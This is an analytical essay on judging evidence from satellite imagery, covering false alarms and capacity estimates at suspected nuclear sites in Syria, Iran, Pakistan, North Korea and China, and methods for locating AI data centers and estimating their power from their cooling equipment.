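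A reader noticed that the images showed no high-voltage power lines. But a spinning mill of that size would need them as much as a centrifuge plant would, so their absence didn't favor either explanation. Lewis wondered whether Syria had buried the lines, which he thought would be an excellent sign of concealment. It is easy to make the mistake of counting both visible and missing power lines as signs of a centrifuge plant, in which case the lines can't help identify the building.

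Another reader remarked that the Germans ought to be able to check the story about the machines. Paul-Anton Krüger, a journalist at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, took this as a challenge. According to his account in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011), he read the manufacturers' logos in photographs on the factory's website and started calling the companies. A representative of one confirmed that it had installed machines there in 2003, and remembered workers throwing out the old ones, some of them from Textima, an East German state company. Krüger then called a successor to Textima, whose chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, said he had built the factory.

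Grobe had been chief engineer from early 1981 until he handed the factory over in April 1984. He described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image, so the image could not have influenced his description. The main hall held more than 75,000 spindles. Three buildings beside it, presumably the "workshops" that had struck the investigators, were warehouses for raw cotton, raw polyester and finished goods. The polyester warehouse was smaller because the product was two-thirds cotton.

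To check Grobe's dates, Lewis then found a Landsat image from May 1984. The factory is only a faint blue box in it, but Lewis lined it up with a modern image by matching the river and several roads, and two colleagues agreed with the result. The image shows that the building existed by the time Grobe said he had finished it, though not what was inside. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer, Libya, came in January 1984, when construction was almost over. Lewis declared the case closed on November 4, eleven days after his first post, according to the dates in CNS (2011), a note from the James Martin Center. No inspector had visited, but the evidence from the engineer, a supplier, the Arabic articles and the old image was consistent.

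A newspaper printed an unconfirmed report, IAEA experts saw a match in the images, and two anonymous sources told the Associated Press, which published the claim with caveats. Outside image analysts did not make this original mistake. Lewis was reluctant to criticize the IAEA harshly, because an inspector, unlike a reporter, can't call textile companies without alarming people. He also suggested that Khan's network might have designed Libya's plant to look like a textile factory, which would explain the resemblance. If so, anyone searching for that layout should have expected to find textile factories.

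Overhead photographs have also led people to suspect a reactor where there was none. Hibbs recalls that in 2009 a few websites published such photographs of a building in Myanmar and speculated that it was a reactor. The IAEA had already investigated and confirmed that it was a machine shop.

### An enrichment plant under a passport factory

On February 24, 2015, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had made Natanz public, claimed that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at another secret site, deep under the suburbs of Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3 (Washington Times, 2015). Fox News reported details of the claim, including an elevator down to a 650-foot tunnel, four parallel halls as much as 164 feet below the surface, and a photograph of a lead-lined door a foot thick. Iran and six world powers were close to a nuclear deal, and the group wanted the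 United States to halt the talks unless inspectors entered the site immediately.

The site belonged to Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards. The investigation Lewis describes in *Overview* starts with free images from Google Earth. It had 30 pictures of the site, including seven from 2004 to 2008, when the construction supposedly took place. None of the pictures showed the pit that crews normally dig for a large underground hall.

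In Arms Control Wonk's *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), Phil Baxter, a doctoral student, went through other signatures that were missing from the site. He saw no substation, high-voltage lines or tunnel for trucks. Underground halls need ventilation, and the warm air should melt snow above the vents, but a winter image showed no melted patches.

Some of these absences are better evidence than others. A small research plant would need less power and fewer deliveries than a full enrichment plant, and Baxter allowed for this when discussing the trucks. He also noted that more than a dozen images over ten years showed no vehicle on the grounds. But a passport factory gets deliveries too, so the empty grounds mostly reflect how seldom anyone photographed the site. Crews could also have dug the tunnel from a shaft without opening a large pit, though they would still have had to put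 the rubble somewhere. Lewis wrote that the images raised serious doubts about the claim but did not conclusively disprove it.

The next test was whether the plant would fit. Tamara Patton, a researcher who had also modeled Hasaka, used photographs to build three-dimensional computer models of the known centrifuge plants in Iran and North Korea. An enrichment plant needs a lot of space around its centrifuges for control systems, equipment that feeds uranium gas in and takes it out, and heated vessels that turn the uranium compound into gas. The group had described four narrow halls joined by one passage. Lewis concludes in *Computer Aided Modeling* that even a plant as small as the one at Yongbyon would probably not fit there. The group's drawing was not to scale, which made this harder to notice. The models could test only the basement the group had described.

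The door was the strongest evidence against the claim of an underground enrichment plant at Matiran. Uranium gives off mainly alpha particles, which a couple of sheets of paper can stop, so an enrichment plant does not need a lead-lined door. Analysts soon found the photograph of the door on the website of GMP, an Iranian company that makes heavy doors for bank vaults. The full picture showed windows, which ruled out an underground hall. The file did not record a location, but the photograph matched others from GMP's factory, and Lewis's team found the building in satellite images of an industrial park. They had high confidence that the door was not at Matiran and moderate confidence about which GMP building it was in.

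Lewis and Krüger also found a European contractor who had been to Matiran. He had recorded his drives with GPS and uploaded them to OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project. Lewis explains in *Civil Data* that the time stamps showed the contractor had driven straight into what the group called a restricted military zone, without long stops at checkpoints. The contractor told Lewis that the site made identity documents and that foreign contractors visited all the time. Lewis confirmed from the contractor's social media that he worked for a company that makes machines for that industry.

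A contractor who saw nothing unusual can't rule out a hidden basement, but by then the only evidence for one was a claim by the people who had supplied the photograph of the door.

### When the images are not enough

Tunnels give an analyst much less to work with. In 1998, US spy satellites photographed a large underground construction site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Lewis recounts that the unit digging it had also dug the tunnels at Yongbyon, and some analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it might be a secret reactor and reprocessing plant. American inspectors later visited the site and found it suitable for neither. The analysts had better images than anyone could buy, but their evidence from outside the images was weak, because a military unit that digs tunnels can dig them for many purposes.

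In November 2026 outside analysts faced a similar problem in central Iran and left the answer open. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, credits a Twitter user with first spotting the new tunnels. Lair guessed that Iran was building a missile base for the Revolutionary Guards, because the entrances and location resembled those of known bases. But missile bases have characteristic buildings above ground, such as garages and buildings for checking missiles, and Iran had not put any up yet. If Iran finished the site without them, Lair wrote, analysts would have to reconsider. Lair also estimated that the tunnels could be 150 to 200 meters deep or more, compared with 80 to 100 meters for Fordow. The depth is weak evidence of the site's purpose, since Iran would want to protect both missiles and centrifuges from bombs.

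The Institute published its own analysis of the site, which it called Behjatabad, on November 25. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility*, the Institute dated the first land clearing to between December 7 and 12, 2025, and expected the outer fence to enclose about 12,000 acres. It thought the unusually fast construction and the security could fit several military purposes, including missiles. The Institute said the site's function "is not clear at this time" (quoted in Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran's mysterious underground complex*) and that a "nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out" (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

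Both analyses were right to leave the purpose open, but Lair's is more useful because readers can learn from it what to look for next. A nuclear purpose is hard to rule out for almost any tunnel until somebody goes inside. The site's position halfway between the nuclear complexes at Isfahan and Natanz, which news reports emphasized, is weak evidence of such a purpose. The site is not very close to either complex, at about 62 kilometers from each, and Iran has dug underground military sites all over the country.

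A site's history can help analysts work out what a building is for. In November 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* described a large object in a new building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Iran International's *Iran resumes building at alleged former nuclear weapons site* (2025) gives the object's size as about 36 meters by 12 and quotes the Institute's warning that images alone could not fully determine what it was. The Institute still had reason to suspect a vessel for containing explosions because Taleghan 2 had been part of Iran's earlier nuclear weapons program, whereas a big metal cylinder at an ordinary chemical plant would probably be a tank.

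### Why most alarms can be false

How much a match means depends on how rare the suspected thing is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a region has 1,000 large buildings and 10 of them are hidden data centers. An analyst who examines them all recognizes 90 percent of the data centers and mistakes 5 percent of the other buildings for data centers.

| | Flagged as data centers | Not flagged | Total |
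|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other buildings | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

The analyst is good at the job, but only 9 of about 59 flags (15 percent) are correct. There are so many other buildings that even a small error rate produces more false positives than there are real sites.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. An equally accurate second test of the 59 flagged buildings would then keep about 8 of the data centers and only 2 or 3 of the other buildings. Checking a permit or calling a supplier is a much better second test than asking a colleague to look at the same picture, because a building that fooled the first analyst will probably fool the colleague too.

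A good tip also helps because it raises the share of data centers among the buildings being checked. If 50 of 100 buildings were data centers, the same analyst would correctly flag 45 of them and mistakenly flag only 2 or 3 others. Epoch AI was closer to this situation when it searched a Mississippi county where it already knew Amazon had data centers.

At Hasaka, the investigators had an unconfirmed newspaper report. They had also searched a whole city for something suspicious, so it is less surprising that they found a match. Factories often have one large hall with smaller buildings around it, and shaded parking is normal in a hot country. Secret centrifuge plants are extremely rare. The resemblance was therefore much weaker evidence than the phrase "unlikely coincidence" implies.

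### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together because many other buildings have one of the three. A factory may have its own substation, and a hospital has backup generators. Cooling equipment is the strongest evidence of the three because AI chips give off an unusual amount of heat. Analysts can still mistake one type of cooling equipment for another, which matters most when they estimate capacity.

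The Federation of American Scientists advises looking at a building's edges to tell a data hall from a warehouse. If there are only trucks and loading areas, the building is likely a warehouse. This test works for a finished building in a sharp image, but it is harder to apply during construction. In the sequence the federation describes, crews install the cooling equipment and substations only after the roof and outer walls, so a data center lacks these identifying features for much of its construction.

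Analysts can also misread these features. A substation next to a data hall may serve somebody else. Near the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, the local utility has a power station in a rectangular building with a white roof, which looks roughly like a data hall. In hot countries the substation may be indoors, where an analyst could easily miss it. The federation drew most of its patterns from American sites and warns that they are guidelines rather than rules.

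Missing features are weaker evidence for AI data centers than they were at Matiran. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so an analyst who required visible fans would reject real AI data centers, including Amazon's standard ones. Comparing a building with a known example, as Epoch AI did in Mississippi, works as long as the company keeps using the same design. Epoch AI expects Amazon's fanless design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

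The federation therefore doubts that analysts could identify large data centers without knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. It also regards automatic detection as mostly conceptual for now. The base-rate problem would be worse for software that scanned a whole country, since even a very low error rate would cause it to flag many warehouses and factories by mistake.

### AI or ordinary computing?

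Even a correct identification may show only that the building is a data center. Ordinary data centers also need cooling, backup power and a grid connection. The federation's pictures of chillers include sites run by Equinix in England and Digital Realty in Chicago, companies that rent out space for all kinds of computing.

Epoch AI focuses on recent sites, which helps because they are more likely to be built for AI. But it often has to infer which chips a site uses from the owner and the date. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200 chips unless it has better information. That is a reasonable guess for a company that buys a lot of AI chips, but Microsoft also runs ordinary cloud services.

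The name on a permit may not reveal which AI developer uses a data center, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. An analyst can therefore correctly identify the building, its owner and even its chips without knowing whose models run there.

Suppliers and utilities are often the best source of outside evidence, as they were at Hasaka. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking two of the substations for Colossus, including one it had yet to build. The construction company Mortenson has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The owner of a secret data center would tell its contractors to keep quiet, but it would need a lot of them, and builders like to advertise. In 2011 Grobe's company still listed the Hasaka factory on its website, 27 years after he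 handed it over.

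## Estimating capacity from what is visible

To estimate a site's capacity, an analyst measures or counts something visible, such as the width of a reactor part or the number of fans on a roof, and multiplies it by figures from similar equipment elsewhere. The estimate will be somewhat off if those figures don't quite fit the site, and it can be off by a factor of ten if the analyst misidentifies the equipment.

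### Fifty bombs a year from a metal ring

In July 2006 the Institute revealed that Pakistan was building a second plutonium reactor at Khushab, a nuclear complex in Punjab. Even the critics accepted that the reactor was there, but the Institute also thought that it was enormous. Albright and Brannan (2006), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*, put its power at over 1,000 MWt, about 20 times that of the reactor already running there. They reasoned as follows:

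1. An image from June 2005 showed a round metal object inside the unfinished building. They measured it at about 5 meters across.
2. They took it for the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and the heavy water.
3. Using standard figures for heavy water reactors, they estimated that a vessel that wide could support more than 1,000 MWt.
4. At full power for 220 days a year, such a reactor would make over 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium.
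5. At 4 to 5 kilograms per weapon, that would be enough for 40 to 50 weapons a year.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic. *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 2015) assumes that these reactors make 0.95 to 0.97 grams of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat. Operating 220 days a year, a 1,000 MWt reactor would make about 210 kilograms, and a 50 MWt reactor would make 10 to 11 kilograms, enough for about two weapons. So the alarm depended almost entirely on what the ring was and how much power a vessel of that size implied.

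Albright and Brannan warned that the power estimate "remains uncertain" without confirmation from Pakistan. They also pointed out that the reactor might need 100 to 150 tonnes of heavy water, while the plant at Khushab could make only about 13 tonnes a year. At that rate, filling the reactor would have taken 8 to 12 years. This shortage was a reason to doubt the estimate of a thousand megawatts, but they offered it only as a possible explanation for the slow construction.

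Jeffrey Lewis admired the find, which had made the front page of the *Washington Post*, but after a few days of trying he could not reproduce the calculation. As he explained in Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006), reactors of the same type produce roughly the same power per cubic meter, so the calculation requires the vessel's volume, and the image showed only its width. If a vessel's height grows in proportion to its width, its power grows with the cube of the width, so a vessel three times as wide as the old one would produce 27 times the power, or about 1,400 MWt. But the old vessel was hidden under a dome, so its size could not be measured for the comparison. Lewis suspected that an insider had helped. Albright and Brannan soon wrote that "knowledgeable sources" had examined images of both vessels, so part of the estimate came from people whom readers could not question.

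Cubing the width also magnifies measurement errors. Each pixel covered about 0.7 meters, so the ring was only about seven pixels wide. Measuring it one pixel too wide would add 14 percent to the width and nearly 50 percent to the estimated power. That is a large error, but it is far too small to raise an estimate from 50 MWt to 1,000 MWt.

### Shield or vessel?

Thomas Cochran directed the nuclear program at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In *What is the Size of Khushab II?*, Cochran (2006) accepted the measurement but argued that the ring was probably an iron radiation shield and that a smaller reactor vessel would go inside it. India's CIRUS reactor produced 40 MWt in a vessel about 2.8 meters wide, surrounded by a layer of graphite and two thick iron rings. Together, the rings had an inner diameter of 4.7 meters and an outer diameter of 5.4 meters,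 about the same as the ring at Khushab. India's Dhruva reactor produced 100 MWt and had a 3.7-meter vessel in a vault about 6 meters wide. Cochran estimated the new Pakistani reactor's capacity at 40 to 100 MWt.

Albright and Brannan (2006), in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor*, had answered an earlier version of this argument. They said that crews normally build the vessel before the shield around it, and that only one round metal object was visible. Earlier images had shown metal rings piled outside the building before a crane lifted them in for welding. They expected the metal in a concrete shield to be wire and reinforcing bars, not anything so substantial.

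The CIRUS reactor is a good counterexample to that last point, because its shield contained solid iron rings, each about 15 centimeters thick. Cochran also found that the reactors he checked had factory-made vessels that crews then installed at the site. Metal rings lifted into a building by crane are therefore at least as consistent with a shield as with a vessel. Cochran's own argument had a weakness too, because he agreed with the Institute that the size of a reactor building is a poor guide to the reactor's power, but then used the building's size as evidence that the reactor was closer to Dhruva than to the big American ones.

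Even if the ring was the vessel, its width was not enough to determine the reactor's power. The Institute's best comparison was with American reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, whose vessels were about 5 meters wide. Those reactors started at about 300 MWt in the mid-1950s, and within a decade their operators had raised them to over 2,000 MWt. Scaling up from CIRUS or Dhruva with the cube rule gives only about 240 MWt for a 5-meter vessel. Albright and Brannan chose a much higher figure because heavy water is expensive and Pakistan would want to use it efficiently. They stressed that they were estimating what the reactor could eventually do and that Pakistan might run it at less, a distinction that readers of a headline about 50 bombs a year were unlikely to notice.

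The US government supported the smaller figure. Business Recorder's *US disputes report on new Khushab nuclear reactor* (2006) quotes a National Security Council spokesman as saying that government experts "believe the analysis is wrong." Cochran cites a State Department spokesman who said the reactor would be less than a tenth as capable as the Institute claimed. Dawn reported that other officials had told the *New York Times* that the new reactor was about the size of the old one and might replace it. In an interview with The Washington Times (2006), Pakistan's ambassador called the Institute's estimate "grossly exaggerated" but conceded that the reactor would bring some increase.

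These people probably knew more than the outside analysts, but they also had reasons to play the reactor down. For example, the Bush administration was trying to get a nuclear deal with India through Congress. They also published no evidence, so outsiders needed a test they could carry out themselves.

### What the cooling towers showed

Cochran had proposed such a test. Pakistan had not yet built the new reactor's cooling system, whose size would show roughly how much heat the reactor could produce. The first reactor had a row of eight fan-driven cooling cells, 58 meters long and 10 meters wide, which is 580 square meters. A Russian estimate from the late 1950s put the most that such towers can remove at 0.093 to 0.116 megawatts per square meter:

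- 580 × 0.093 = 54 MWt
- 580 × 0.116 = 67 MWt

The result is a little above the 40 to 50 MWt that most analysts assumed for the first reactor. The difference is reasonable because towers remove less heat in a hot climate like Khushab's. By the same figures, a 1,000-MWt reactor would need 8,600 to 10,800 square meters of towers, or 15 to 19 rows like that one. Cochran predicted that 8 to 16 cells at the second reactor would be strong evidence for a capacity of 50 to 100 MWt.

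The Institute for Science and International Security had considered the size of the cooling towers when it studied the first reactor in *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000). In 2006, the second reactor had no towers to measure, so the Institute based its estimate on the part it could see.

Pakistan finished the towers within a few years. *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers* (Brannan, 2010) reported that an image from December 31, 2009, showed what looked like steam coming from them. Several analysts then used the towers to estimate the reactor's power. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, compared them with the first reactor's towers. *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis* (Patton, 2012) used three-dimensional models to check whether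 the towers' area was a fair guide to power, and concluded that it was for small reactors of this kind. The Institute revised its estimate in 2015.

| Who | When | Power of the second reactor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright and Brannan | July 2006 | over 1,000 MWt | width of the ring |
| Cochran | September 2006 | 40 to 100 MWt | similar reactors elsewhere |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | 2010 | similar to the first reactor, about 50 MWt | resemblance of the cooling towers |
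| Patton | 2012 | 40 to 90 MWt | area of the cooling towers |
| Albright | 2015 | 80 to 120 MWt | evaluation of the cooling towers |

The later estimates still differ by about a factor of two, and they can't be checked against the reactor's actual power because Pakistan has never disclosed it. But every estimate based on the towers is around a tenth of the 2006 figure or less.

Albright conceded in 2015 that the power was "not as great as originally predicted." He maintained that the newer reactors were about twice as powerful as the first, and described the 2006 figure as a judgment of the reactor's "ultimate capability." He also still called the ring a reactor vessel. He could be right about the ring, in which case the mistake was assuming that Pakistan would get nearly as much power per cubic meter as the Americans had. Cochran's explanation seems more likely, because it doesn't require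 Pakistan to have built a vessel far larger than it needed.

Pakistan later built a third and a fourth reactor at Khushab. Albright estimated that the four together, at normal power, would make about 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly a third of what the Institute had once expected from the second reactor alone. *Khushab Reactors Operational While New Construction Progresses* (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2016) put the growth in Pakistan's plutonium weapons at "several" a year.

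### Three thousand warheads from a network of tunnels

In late 2011, a 363-page study by Georgetown University students, led by former Pentagon official Phillip Karber, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. The usual estimate was about 250, according to AFP's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force* (2011). The study drew on Google Earth, blogs, military journals and a fictionalized Chinese TV show.

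Karber was right that China had dug an enormous number of tunnels for its missile forces. The Pentagon had told Congress that there might be 5,000 kilometers of them. He asked why China would need so many for only about 300 warheads. The Carnegie Endowment answered by citing the MX missile program, which was one response to many Americans' fear in the late 1970s that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy their land-based missiles. A country with few warheads has even more reason to worry about losing them. Long tunnels are therefore consistent with a small arsenal or a large one, and nobody knows of a standard number of warheads per kilometer.

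Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, based his estimate on China's nuclear material instead. He calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would take 9 to 12 tons of plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium. China had about 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. That was enough plutonium for at most 450 to 600 warheads. He put the actual number at about 240, because countries keep some material in reserve and need missiles or aircraft to carry the warheads. Lewis made a similar calculation in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). His estimate was probably no more than 375 warheads, with an extreme upper limit of 700. The plutonium figures are also estimates, but they would have to be too low by a factor of four or more to allow 3,000 warheads.

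The study also misidentified a valley near Kunming in satellite images as a base for DF-31 missiles, which travel on very large trucks. Kristensen placed a picture of the truck over the satellite image and showed that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the site was probably an ammunition depot. The study also counted all of China's ballistic missiles as nuclear, although most of them were conventional or could carry either kind of warhead.

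Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Lewis found that the large warhead numbers came from Chinese blog posts, not from the tunnels. They traced the numbers back to a 1995 discussion on Usenet, an early internet forum, and from there to a Hong Kong magazine, which seems to have copied its figures, with small changes, from a 1986 article by an American. Karber told the *Washington Post* that he didn't have "the slightest idea" how many weapons China really had, and that nobody else in arms control did either. His claim about everyone else isn't true, since an analyst can rule out 3,000 without knowing the exact number. A defense official told AFP that the Pentagon had reviewed the study and was not changing its assessment.

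China has greatly expanded its arsenal since then, and has dug the silo fields that outside analysts found in 2021. Kristensen's 2025 estimate, cited in a Cipher Brief interview with him, was about 600 warheads, still only a fifth of what the Georgetown study suggested China might have had 14 years earlier.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers in much the way that Cochran proposed for Khushab, by measuring the equipment that gets rid of the heat. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit in an image, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

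1. IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
2. Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)
3. H100-equivalents = number of chips × speed of each chip relative to an H100

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead in the second formula allows for everything else the computers need, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. This second overhead is about 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 systems, so for every watt that goes to an AI chip, about three-quarters of a watt goes to this other equipment.

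Estimates for Colossus 2 can be partly checked because the company later disclosed some of the figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis had counted 119 on August 22 and also estimated about 200 megawatts, which it thought could power about 110,000 chips in GB200 systems. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later stated in a securities filing that the first group of computers had about 110,000 GB200 processors and used about 210 megawatts of "compute power." Each of these chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 278,000 H100s.

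Epoch AI uses "compute power" to mean power for the servers alone. Adding 14 percent for the other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power, and cooling would raise the site's total further. Confusing these measures could easily cause an error as large as one from miscounting the chillers.

The second formula also requires knowing the generation of the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the older mix of chips at Colossus 1, the first Memphis site, provides 276,000 H100-equivalents from 340 megawatts. The same power would support about 400,000 with the newer chips at Colossus 2. An analyst who measured the cooling at Colossus 1 perfectly but assumed it had the newer chips would overestimate its computing capacity by about 45 percent.

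### The wrong kind of fan

Epoch AI made its clearest error on Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. The analysts mistook its large fans for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which they thought was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the original figure.

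From directly overhead, cooling towers and coolers that blow air past pipes can both look like rows of big circles, but cooling towers remove much more heat because they evaporate water. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted 14 tower fans, each 5.5 meters wide, and estimated that each could remove about 15 megawatts of heat. Fairwater has 172 fans, each about 6 meters wide, according to Tom's Hardware, and they cool water in a closed loop. If they all serve the first building, each removes only about 2 megawatts.

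At Khushab too, the analysts probably measured the object correctly but then applied figures for a different piece of equipment. Measuring more carefully would not have helped in either case. At Khushab, Cochran looked at the parts of similar reactors and then proposed waiting for the cooling towers. For a data center, an analyst can view the site from another angle. At a sister site near Atlanta, Epoch AI used drone images as well as its cooling model, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the first two buildings at a combined 321 megawatts.

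The analysts noticed the 1.5-gigawatt error because the estimate was absurdly high. If they had made the opposite mistake and taken cooling towers for air-cooled condensers, their estimate would have been much lower and might have looked plausible.

Their published figures for Fairwater were still too high for a while. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected a total of 3.3 gigawatts for four buildings by late 2027, or more than 800 megawatts each, and called this "somewhat more speculative" than its other estimates. The current figure for the first building is 369 megawatts, or about 440 megawatts if cooling and other overhead add the 20 percent that Epoch AI usually assumes for companies like Microsoft. Microsoft has since changed the plan for the rest of the site, so the old and new totals are hard to compare, but the estimate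 for the first building has fallen by nearly half.

### How accurate are the estimates?

In two cases, Epoch AI obtained the actual cooling capacity, and its estimates nearly matched it. In Omaha, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts, while a permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 212 megawatts using standard conversions. In other cases, the analysts had a less direct reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

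The model would probably be less accurate at a new site than in these results, because the analysts tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI discloses this in a note and adds that the largest error was higher before the tuning. The usual remedy is to leave some sites out of the tuning and test the model on those. For example, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a model that predicts power from floor area, climate and other features. The researchers trained it on some of the sites with known power and tested it on the rest, in one case using 85 percent for training and 15 percent for testing.

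Epoch AI's more cautious figure is that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, that range is roughly 360 to 700 megawatts. The other 20 percent of estimates, or about 20 of the 99 sites in the database, would be further off. Product specifications suggest that estimates of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because an operator can run the same equipment at different settings. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The Fairwater estimate was off by a factor of four, but that error came from applying the wrong model.

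Floor area is easier to measure than cooling, and the 2026 study found that it is closely related to power across large data centers. It is less useful for tracking a single site over time. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, xAI put that data center in a former Electrolux building, and its IT power grew from 35 megawatts in August 2024 to 340 in July 2025. An analyst who measured only the building would have missed most of that growth. Both sides of the Khushab debate had distrusted the size of the reactor building for a similar reason.

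Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power per building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. The highest is 37 percent above the lowest, which is good agreement unless all six rely on the same company statement.

Substations can provide another estimate. At Colossus 1, the Memphis utility had labeled one planned substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that another was about the same size and inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts. This matched the utility's announcement of the extra power. The federation also reports that Epoch AI's cooling calculations for the site gave 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Because the range is so wide, this agreement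 is only weak evidence that the cooling method is accurate.

Anthropic, which now rents Colossus 1, announced in May 2026 that the site had more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. These figures agree with Epoch AI's estimates of 340 megawatts and 230,000 chips, but they are a weak test of the cooling model because Elon Musk had already published a breakdown of the chips.

### Musk's gigawatt

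Rough estimates are enough to test a claim that is far from the truth. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale computing cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Even twice that much cooling could not have supported a gigawatt of computers. Epoch AI estimated the IT power of the computers in use at 239 megawatts that January and 490 megawatts in early April.

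By June 2026 the site was much closer to a gigawatt, with 946 megawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI derived that figure from the company's filing, which had described the next expansion, and used images to judge whether the expansion had happened. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the gas turbines were somewhat lower, at about 850 and 900 megawatts. Cleanview, also using satellite images, separately estimated that there were 59 turbines in mid-May with a capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Dividing that by 1.4, Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead at such companies, gives about 930 megawatts.

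These figures are all within about 10 percent of one another, which is strong evidence that the site could power and cool that many computers. It is weaker evidence that the computers were there, because SpaceX could have installed all the turbines and coolers but only half the chips.

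## Judging whether a site is operating and what comes next

An outside analyst may claim that construction has reached a certain stage, that the site is running, or that its owner is about to do something with it. Each claim needs its own evidence, though news stories often slide from one to the next. An analyst can follow construction by comparing images from different dates, but even a complete count of turbines and coolers doesn't show that they have been switched on. Operation leaves traces such as steam or scorch marks, which an image captures only if a satellite passes at the right time. The owner's next step depends on a decision the owner may not have made yet.

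### More traffic at Pickaxe Mountain

Since 2020 Iran has been digging a tunnel complex under a mountain that analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile south of Natanz. On September 9, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. CSIS analysts used six years of radar and optical images to measure how much the ground had changed, and found more road activity in 2026 than in the previous years.

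A dirt road changes when heavy vehicles use it, but also when a crew regrades it, so the measurements can't be read as a count of trucks. They are good evidence that work increased, but they don't show what the vehicles carried. CSIS said it could neither confirm nor refute claims that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. It saw reason to doubt that Iran was enriching uranium there, because so much construction was still under way. Albright (2026), in *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain*, had also judged in July that the site was not yet operating. That is probably right, but construction doesn't rule out operation in one part of a site. The pilot plant at Natanz already had centrifuges in early 2003, while crews were still building the main halls.

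CSIS was also cautious about the depth of the tunnels. Some analysts had estimated 80 to 100 meters from the size of the piles of excavated rock. But a tunnel of a given length and width produces the same amount of rock whether it runs down, up or level, so the size of the piles doesn't indicate its depth.

Claims about the pace of construction depend on the starting date. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso found in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that work as of September 2025 was in line with activity before the June war, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They saw late-stage construction but no acceleration. CSIS compared images from June 30 and September 30, 2025, and concluded that the pace had picked up. Both could be right if work slowed during the war and then recovered. A six-year series of images is less sensitive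 to the choice of starting date than a pair.

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images were not enough to show what was happening at the mountain and that IAEA inspectors should check. He was right that images were not enough, but as CSIS pointed out, his government was keeping the inspectors out.

### Steam and scorch marks

The Institute had known about the fourth reactor at Khushab since early 2011. An image from January 15, 2015, showed steam coming from the reactor's cooling system, and the next day the Institute reported that the reactor was operating, according to Defense News. Steam is much stronger evidence of operation than a finished building, because something has to heat the water.

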